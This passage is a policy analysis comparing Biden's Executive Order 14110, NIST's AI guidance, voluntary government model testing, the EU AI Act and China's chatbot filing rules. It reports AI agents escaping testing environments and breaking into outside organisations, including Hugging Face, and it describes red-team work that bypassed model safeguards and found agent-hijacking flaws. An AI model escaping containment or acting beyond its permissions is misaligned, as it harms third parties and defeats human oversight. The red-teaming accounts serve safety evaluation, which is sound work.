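Some researchers would keep a technical threshold but base it on a better measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with a similar record of loss for Anthropic's models. Kaplan finds loss excellent for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, because officials cannot tell from it what reinforcement learning adds.

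Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, together with an index of several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler discuss most of the other candidates in the table.

| Measure | What would trigger the duty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting text fall below a set level | Misses abilities that the model gains from later training |
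| Effective compute | Compute passes a limit after an adjustment for better methods | Nobody agrees how to make the adjustment, and the figures may reveal trade secrets |
| Moving percentile | The model is among the largest of its year | A developer cannot know in advance, and officials need figures for every other model |
| Number of users | The model passes a set audience | Nobody knows the number before release, and one malicious user may be enough |
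| Estimated risk | Experts' estimate of likely harm passes a limit | There is little past data, and experts may overlook a danger |

### Combining triggers

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested. This avoids testing thousands of harmless models, but it fails when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody then has to run the test that would have revealed the danger.

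A combined trigger can also require two conditions together. Anthropic's proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by large developers, which protects small companies but leaves out any that have a very capable model. Covering developers that meet either condition would miss fewer cases but bring in more firms.

Either computing power or tested capability should be enough to trigger a reporting duty. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, seven of them American, so even a tenfold cut in the order's threshold would have added few companies in 2025. The Commerce Department could also have kept the power to question a smaller developer whose model did alarmingly well in public tests. A licence would need more caution, since covering a model by mistake could delay it for months. Computing power or spending might reasonably determine who has to apply,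 but a refusal should depend on evidence about the model itself.

### The missing measurements

Companies already hold many of the figures needed to tell which trigger works best. Officials would need each major model's total training compute, including later stages and any teacher model, and its results on a common set of tests for dangerous abilities. If the first models to show a dangerous ability nearly always used more than some amount of compute, a threshold at that amount would be a good filter. If they were scattered across the range, officials would do better to filter by company.

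Section 4.2 could not have provided this comparison, because its main reporting rule required companies to report test results only for models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Those results could have shown that the threshold was too low, but not that it was too high. BIS could have collected the missing results with a single survey of companies whose models fell below the threshold.

Officials would also need to know how often capability tests miss a dangerous model. They could give models that had passed to a second team with more time and better tools, and count how many it found dangerous. If the number was high, a test result should not be the only trigger. This would require access to the models as well as reports, and companies would probably want both kept confidential. McCandlish acknowledged that even his general statement about Claude's training compute would weaken Anthropic's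 competitive position somewhat.

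## Whether guidance changes conduct without a mandate

A threshold can determine which developers must report, but not how they should test a model or what they should do after a bad result. Biden left those questions to NIST, which had technical experts but no power over companies. Its guidance would matter only if developers followed it voluntarily or somebody else made it compulsory.

### The framework of January 2023

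NIST published a framework for managing the risks of AI in January 2023, before the order. Congress had told it in 2020 to write one, and the framework went through several drafts and drew comments from hundreds of people and organisations, according to Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) quotes NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, as saying it would help organisations with stated AI principles to "convert those principles into practice".

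The framework divides this work into four functions, which Jones Day's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) summarises. For a hospital buying software that looks for tumours in X-rays, they might mean the following:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for the software and who may switch it off.
- Map: work out which patients it will examine and how a mistake could harm them.
- Measure: compare its readings with those of experienced radiologists, and keep checking after installation.
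- Manage: put money and staff time into the worst problems, for instance by having a doctor review the scans it most often misreads.

NIST's framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so a hospital and a frontier developer can use the same document. But two developers could also both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

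### What NIST wrote for the order

Section 4.1 gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework and its guide to secure software to generative AI, and to write guidelines for red-teaming. NIST published a document for each.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as AI 600-1, applies the 2023 framework to generative AI. It describes 12 risks, from help with weapons to false statements and stolen personal data. NIST's suggestions for managing them include setting minimum standards for a "go/no-go" decision before release, planning tests for weapons and hacking abilities before building a highly capable model, and having a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. NIST did not say what the minimum standards should be. It also left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, and cited research in which language models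 gave people planning biological attacks little more help than a search engine. This was a reasonable account of the evidence in 2024, but it made the document more useful to companies deploying chatbots than to those building the next frontier models.

The second document, SP 800-218A, extends NIST's guide to secure software development to cover problems that ordinary software does not have, such as somebody tampering with training data or stealing model weights.

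The third, AI 800-1, is the most relevant to section 4.2. It was written by the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up at NIST after Biden signed the order. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven objectives, which begin with identifying possible misuse before training and end with telling the public how the developer manages it. According to the draft, safeguards are often brittle, few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate, and a model's result on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

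Industry groups used this uncertainty to ask for softer wording. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" if it could not explain how to carry them out. The AI Alliance, another industry group, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. Companies are more likely to follow advice they helped write, though they may also have argued against the parts that would cost them most.

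### One recommendation in practice

AI 800-1 recommends that developers use red teams to test whether an attacker could bypass a model's safeguards. In the earlier example, Tamarack's testers bypassed its model's refusals in an afternoon. Tamarack then added a filter, which blocked about half of their requests. If Tamarack followed the recommendation, it would test the filter much more thoroughly.

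The company would first recruit virologists and people skilled at defeating safeguards, preferably outsiders who would lose nothing by embarrassing it. It would give them a precise goal and reward them for reaching it. For safety, the goal might be a plan for making a harmless virus, but this task should be no harder than the dangerous one. Otherwise, the team might fail at the substitute even though an attacker could complete the dangerous task.

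Tamarack would then tell the team at least as much about the filter as an attacker could learn. If the team had two weeks and an attacker might have a year, the company would try to compensate for the shorter time, perhaps by dividing the task into easier parts or giving the team extra access to the model. It would test the model without the filter, with it, and inside the finished product. It would also record who took part, how long they had and how far they got.

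If the team succeeds in three days, the draft recommends that Tamarack consider adding safeguards, releasing the model to fewer people or delaying it. The company should also leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the release.

This advice is demanding, and a developer that took it seriously would learn far more than Tamarack did in its afternoon. But the decision to release still depends on the company's own tolerance for risk. Tamarack could write that three days of expert work was enough of an obstacle, file the document, release the model, and fairly claim to have followed the guidance.

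### From advice to obligation

The drafters planned two ways for NIST's advice to gain legal force. The more direct was the reporting duty in section 4.2, which required developers to report how their models performed in red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST". An official reading Tamarack's report could have seen that its testers had only two weeks and asked why.

NIST had not finished that guidance when Trump revoked the order. It had released the second draft of AI 800-1 five days earlier, on 15 January 2025, and invited comments until 15 March (NIST, 2025). By then there was no reporting duty for the guidance to support. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still called it a draft.

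The other planned route was section 4.3, under which the Department of Homeland Security was to build NIST's framework into guidelines for critical infrastructure, and the agencies responsible for each industry were to work towards making them compulsory. Delegation makes sense because an energy regulator knows more about power stations than NIST does, but it also creates several stages at which a policy can stall. Homeland Security published its guidelines in April 2024, organised around the framework's four functions. The next deadline fell in late December, about four weeks before the revocation, and no general mandate followed.

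Government purchasing is a third route. From 2022, for example, OMB told agencies to get written statements from their software suppliers that the suppliers followed certain practices in NIST's older guide to secure software. The government's standard form for these statements came out in March 2024, four months before NIST finished the AI version of the guide, so it did not cover the new practices. In October 2024, OMB released instructions for buying AI systems. They were to apply to new solicitations from late March 2025, but Trump's OMB replaced them in April.

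NIST's advice can be enforced once it is part of a contract. Since the end of 2017, defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information have had to meet NIST's standards for protecting it. In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met such cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. No comparable clause required frontier developers to follow AI 800-1.

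Courts could also use NIST's advice to decide what a careful developer would have done, as Chilson warned. No court is known to have done this in a judgment about a frontier model.

State legislatures have gone further than the federal government. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of certain misuses of AI has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own review and substantially complies with AI 600-1 or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave similar weight to the 2023 framework. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, although a developer can still write a weak one.

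This record is relevant to a fear that delayed Trump's own order in May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that his adviser David Sacks telephoned him on the morning of the planned signing, reportedly to pass on the industry's concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Voluntary rules do sometimes become compulsory, as NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework did for federal agencies when Trump ordered them to use it in 2017. But Biden's order didn't require any private developer to follow NIST's AI guidance.

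### Testing by agreement

Besides writing guidance, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on dangers and how to address them. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

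Buchanan said at CSIS that a company would agree to this because its engineers might know a great deal about AI but very little about biological weapons, which the government had studied for decades. The institute had also hired people the companies respected, including Paul Christiano, who had helped invent some of the techniques they used.

The institute and its British counterpart published two joint reports that autumn. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the American tests, the model solved 13 of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best comparison model solved 14. Testers also used publicly known tricks to get past its safeguards, and it answered most of the questions it should have refused. The second report, in December, covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of the same 40 exercises, including three in cryptography that no comparison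 model had solved.

People outside the companies took these measurements, which the order did not require. But both reports became public only after the models were on sale, and neither described a change or delay that resulted from the tests.

The institute's successor has had clearer effects. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept its agreements. That September, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An intruder could combine them with another attack to take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that its work with the American and British testers had led it to restructure some of its safeguards. These cases are the best evidence that voluntary cooperation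 can change what developers do. But both companies also had a commercial reason to make the changes, so we can learn little from them about what a developer would do if the remedy were to delay a profitable model.

CAISI can test downloadable models without the developer's consent, and in the autumn of 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The report was useful to American customers, but it put no pressure on American developers to improve.

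In 2026, the Commerce Department announced further agreements with frontier companies to test models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has enough staff for the work and cite Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months.

Trump's June order then gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and proposes that research centres already under government contract check the results. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang (2026),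 in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. Other developers cannot adopt a standard they are not allowed to read, though secrecy may be necessary for some hacking tests.

NIST has continued some of its work publicly. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. If NIST keeps that data private, developers will find it harder to raise a model's score by training on the questions.

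### Staff, money and deadlines

"We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time," Buchanan said of the order in December 2024. That may be accurate, depending on what counts as a deliverable. Section 4.1 required the Commerce Department to "establish" guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days, but the guidelines published by the deadline were a draft for public comment. Section 4.3 set a date for officials to coordinate work towards a mandate, but not for completing one. An agency could therefore meet every deadline without any developer changing its behaviour.

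NIST met its deadlines with little money. In March 2024, while its staff were writing the documents for the order, Congress cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth. It allowed up to $10 million for the new institute, less than OpenAI could spend on a single training run.

The budget has hardly grown since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, less than Third Way's figure of $15 million and about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

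The center has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the center more money and attention. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress results the industry dislikes. That fear is hard to dismiss while the center publishes no findings. Voluntary testing depends heavily on trust because the testers cannot compel companies to cooperate.

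### Citing a framework and changing practice

Surveys may not show how much a voluntary framework changes conduct. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations were using NIST's older cybersecurity framework in 2015, a year after its publication. But a company can say it "uses" a framework whether it has reorganised its security department or only copied the headings into a policy. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no way of determining who had adopted the framework, and none had reported on improvements across its sector. The 12 organisations the auditors questioned said the framework had helped them, so it may well have worked, but the government could not say how well.

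A survey about AI guidance would have the same weakness. Frontier developers are also so few that an average across thousands of ordinary companies would reveal little about them.

Several frontier developers have safety policies that closely resemble AI 800-1. They name dangerous abilities, plan tests for them and link the results to safeguards. But the resemblance is weak evidence that NIST's guidance changed conduct, because Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the first draft of AI 800-1 appeared that July. NIST may have learned as much from the companies as they did from it. Although the companies largely invented these methods, NIST can still help by writing them down so that other developers can copy them.

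Voluntary policies also weaken as competition increases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later, although it had promised in 2023 to report on its significant new models. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. Even so, without a rule that binds every developer, one careless company could give the others a reason to lower their standards.

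Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments, and the uneven results suggest that developers keep some promises and neglect others. The study did not compare the companies' conduct before and after NIST's guidance appeared, so it cannot show what NIST contributed.

This evidence suggests that guidance works best when companies save effort by following it or learn from it about a problem they already want to fix. There is much less evidence that it gets developers to accept a large burden. Biden's order needed guidance because the compulsory reports might otherwise have contained almost anything, and it needed the reports so that officials could see who was following the guidance.

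### Finding out whether guidance works

A good study would choose specific practices from AI 800-1, such as using outside red teams or testing a model with its safeguards removed, and find out when each developer started them. Researchers would need dated internal records, because published policies show only what a company intended. If developers adopted the recommended practices soon after July 2024, and similar practices that NIST had not mentioned spread more slowly, the guidance probably had an effect.

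Researchers could also test this in California by comparing how often developers broke their own safety policies before and after January 2026, when doing so became punishable by a fine. A sharp fall would suggest that voluntary policies had done little to constrain developers. If there was little change, either developers had already been following their policies or the policies had been too vague to break.

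The most useful evidence would come from decisions that cost developers money, such as postponing a release. Each year, CAISI could publish how many serious problems it had reported to developers, how many they fixed, how long the fixes took, and how often they postponed a release, without naming the companies or giving technical details. If developers repeatedly delayed important models after private warnings, the case for relying on guidance would be much stronger. If they made quick software fixes but never delayed a release, even when a warning was serious enough to justify waiting, that would support a mandate.

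## Comparison with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Unlike Biden's order, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce the dangers they find and protect the models from theft.

The EU AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. It gives them legal duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene if they neglect those duties. People often contrast light reporting in the US with licensing in the EU, and press coverage can encourage this. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, for example, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it could evaluate models before their release, which sounds like an approval process.

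Some of the confusion probably comes from the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in border control. These systems must meet a list of requirements before they go on sale, and for some, an outside body must check that they do. The rules cover particular uses of AI and will not start to apply until December 2027.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The rules apply wherever a company is based. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a RAND guide by Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), notes that they cover American companies that want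 to operate in the EU.

Under Articles 53 and 54, the developer of any such model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

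Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), unless they carry systemic risk. The public summary of training content is close to one of the disclosures O'Reilly had wanted from Biden's order.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, harming health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The dangers in section 4.2 would fit this definition, but so could large-scale discrimination, which the order's first compulsory reports did not cover.

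A general-purpose model can enter the AI Act's "systemic risk" category in two ways. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The rules could therefore cover a small model that is dangerously good at hacking, but only if the Commission learns of that ability. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to such cases.

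The EU's threshold for training compute is a tenth of the American one. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

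The main duties are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

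These duties fill several of the gaps that critics found in section 4.2 of the order. For example, a developer that never tests its model for biological dangers risks breaking European law. Still, Article 55 does not specify how much a developer must reduce a risk or how much security is "adequate". The EU left those details to a voluntary code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage industry codes explaining how to meet the duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. It came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

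The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs it must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and usually also have outsiders evaluate its models. It must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. If it finds a risk unacceptable under its own framework, it must not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

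The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models resembles NIST's AI 800-1 in many ways. In both cases a public body brought in experts, took comments from companies and left each company to decide how much risk was acceptable. The main difference is that the EU code is backed by legal obligations. A company subject to Article 55 of the AI Act that doesn't follow the code must still comply with the article and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

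Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

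Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that companies that refuse to sign the code can expect more requests for information and have to give more detailed answers. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This is a stronger incentive than NIST could offer, though Meta evidently thought it could accept the consequences of refusing.

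### The two regimes point by point

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A president's order, resting on older statutes | A law passed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, until the Commerce Department chose another test | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who is covered | Companies developing or planning such models, and owners of large computing clusters | Companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based |
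| What they must do | Report on training, security and the results of any relevant tests | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| What is published | Nothing | A summary of training content, and a list of models with systemic risk |
| Who enforces | The Commerce Department, through BIS | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Power over release | None | No approval beforehand, but the Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
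| Penalties | A fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ease of repeal | One president's signature | A new law, though the Commission can change the threshold itself |

The duties never overlapped, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

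### One model under both regimes

Suppose both regimes had been in force when Tamarack, an American company, planned a model that would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

In the United States, the model is at half the reporting threshold, so Tamarack doesn't have to report its training plans, security or test results. It does have to report its computing cluster if the cluster exceeds the order's size threshold. A cluster just above that threshold could train this model in about two weeks, so officials might know where the cluster was but not what Tamarack had trained on it. They would learn about the model only if they asked, or if Tamarack had trained it mainly on biological data, for which the threshold was far lower.

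Under the EU rules, Tamarack's model will pass the threshold a fifth of the way through training. Tamarack can work this out from its plans, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. It appoints a representative in Europe, prepares its documents and tests the model. The virus tests go as badly as in the earlier example, and Tamarack adds the same half-effective filter.

The EU AI Act, unlike the order, requires Tamarack to reduce the risk, but it does not specify whether blocking half the requests is enough. If Tamarack has signed the code, it compares the remaining risk with the limit it set for itself. It then sends its report to the AI Office and can release the model the same day.

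The AI Office can now demand more documents from Tamarack and, if those don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask Tamarack for better safeguards if that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Tamarack offers its own remedy during talks with the Office, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

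The law uses the word "request", but a company that refuses one can be fined. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a new laboratory with little income could still be fined up to €15 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to all these offences. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

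The Commission therefore has to find the problem and act, usually after customers have started using the model. This is closer to the law on unsafe toys or kettles than to licensing. A recall, like the withdrawal of a licence, would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

The American order went further than the EU Act in one respect, because its reporting duty began with plans for a training run and did not depend on a sale. If Tamarack trained a model ten times as large and kept it in its own laboratory in Texas, it would have had to report the model under the order but might have no obligations under the Act. The Commission's guidelines count some internal uses as putting a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others, but the Act is much less likely to cover pure research.

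### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission could not impose fines over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. For the previous year it had relied on what its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to try these first. The limit on fines became important that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations.

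The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions went well beyond Biden's order. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that she wanted to know how developers would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they were complying with copyright rules.

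On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thought it was new for Brussels to link a possible recall to particular incidents.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers doubted that the Act covered the incidents, because they had happened during testing.

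The lawyers have a serious argument, because the Act leaves research models out of its definition and also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's "development", and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks out of a simulation fits that exception awkwardly, since its developer never meant to test it in the real world. The Commission's case is much stronger if the model was already on sale. Otherwise, the EU may have to wait for a release before using powers that many people assume it has during training.

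By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules. In October, it was still preparing the procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Several kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This timetable suits a copyright dispute better than a model that people are already using to break into computers.

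The AI Office is also small for the job, although it has far more staff than its American counterpart can afford. It employed 145 people in July, 38 of them on its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Political pressure may also hold the office back. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law that summer, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would face severe consequences.

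### The digital omnibus

The EU has already amended the Act through a package known as the digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which became law the following summer. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products moved to August 2028. The package also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of real people without their consent.

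Parliament and the governments left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged, keeping the 10²⁵ presumption, the powers to restrict a model and the date for enforcement. They also put the AI Office in charge of products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The omnibus shows that a statute can also change quickly when governments think it costs too much. But amending the AI Act took months of public negotiation rather than one signature, and the parts most like Biden's order survived.

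### Compliance and delayed releases

There is some evidence that companies have changed what they tell officials. The Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are carrying it out, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. Biden's order did not require companies to report such an incident. Compliance seems worse with the simplest public duty, which is to publish a summary of training data. Many developers had published only a thin summary or none at all.

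Examples of models that European officials have made safer are harder to find. The questions they asked in August suggest that they were still learning how developers protect and monitor their systems. Biden's drafters hoped to reach the same stage through the order's reporting requirements.

Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in the EU, and critics of the Act say that it keeps new products from Europeans. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US launch, and Meta said a year later that it would not release its next models for images and text there. Both decisions were mainly about data protection law, and both came before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Any delay since then could have the same cause, or the company may have launched first in its home market. The Commission has not clarified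 this, and Cornelißen notes that it declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

### What the American drafters could have borrowed

The Act shows that lawmakers had an option besides reporting and licensing, which was to require developers to test their models and reduce the dangers without making them wait for permission. Congress regulated trains in a similar way when it required automatic couplers. The slowness of licensing is therefore not enough to justify leaving the tests optional.

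Biden could not have copied the Act by executive order because his power to demand information did not let him impose a general duty to make models safer. The Act was also unfinished when he signed his order. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, but negotiators were still arguing about general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The EU needed more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules, while Biden's staff wrote the order in seven months.

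Comparing the order with the Act cannot show which made AI safer. The same few companies sell much the same models in the US and the EU, and three of the largest had published safety policies before the Act's duties applied. The order lasted less than 15 months, and by December 2026 the Commission had held its full powers for only four months. The comparison also cannot show how either affected innovation, because American companies led the field long before either existed.

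The comparison with the EU Act weakens one of the drafters' reasons for stopping at reports. Prabhakar had said that developers had barely begun on testing. European lawmakers faced the same problem, but they made testing compulsory and left the methods to a code that experts could revise. Unsettled methods would be a poor basis for refusing a licence, but lawmakers can still require a developer to look for a danger before anyone has agreed on the best way to measure it.

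## Comparison with China's filing system and the UK's voluntary testing

China's rules for chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before Biden signed his order. Chinese officials test public chatbots by asking them questions before launch, and can block their release. Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed the order. British officials also test models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

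### China's Interim Measures

Seven central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures set no compute threshold, so a small chatbot may have to go through the filing process while a laboratory training a huge model for its own research does not.

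Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and respect privacy and intellectual property. It forbids content that incites subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, among other things. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, this includes ordinary public chatbots. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. They can also have foreign services blocked.

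### From application to launch

Suppose Heron, an invented company in Hangzhou, wants to open its chatbot to the public. It has to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, that the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial office.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, gives the fullest account of what happens next. It draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers described the algorithm filing as largely a formality, but the second filing was much harder. Heron would have to submit a report on its own safety tests, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It would also have to create accounts so that officials could try the chatbot themselves.

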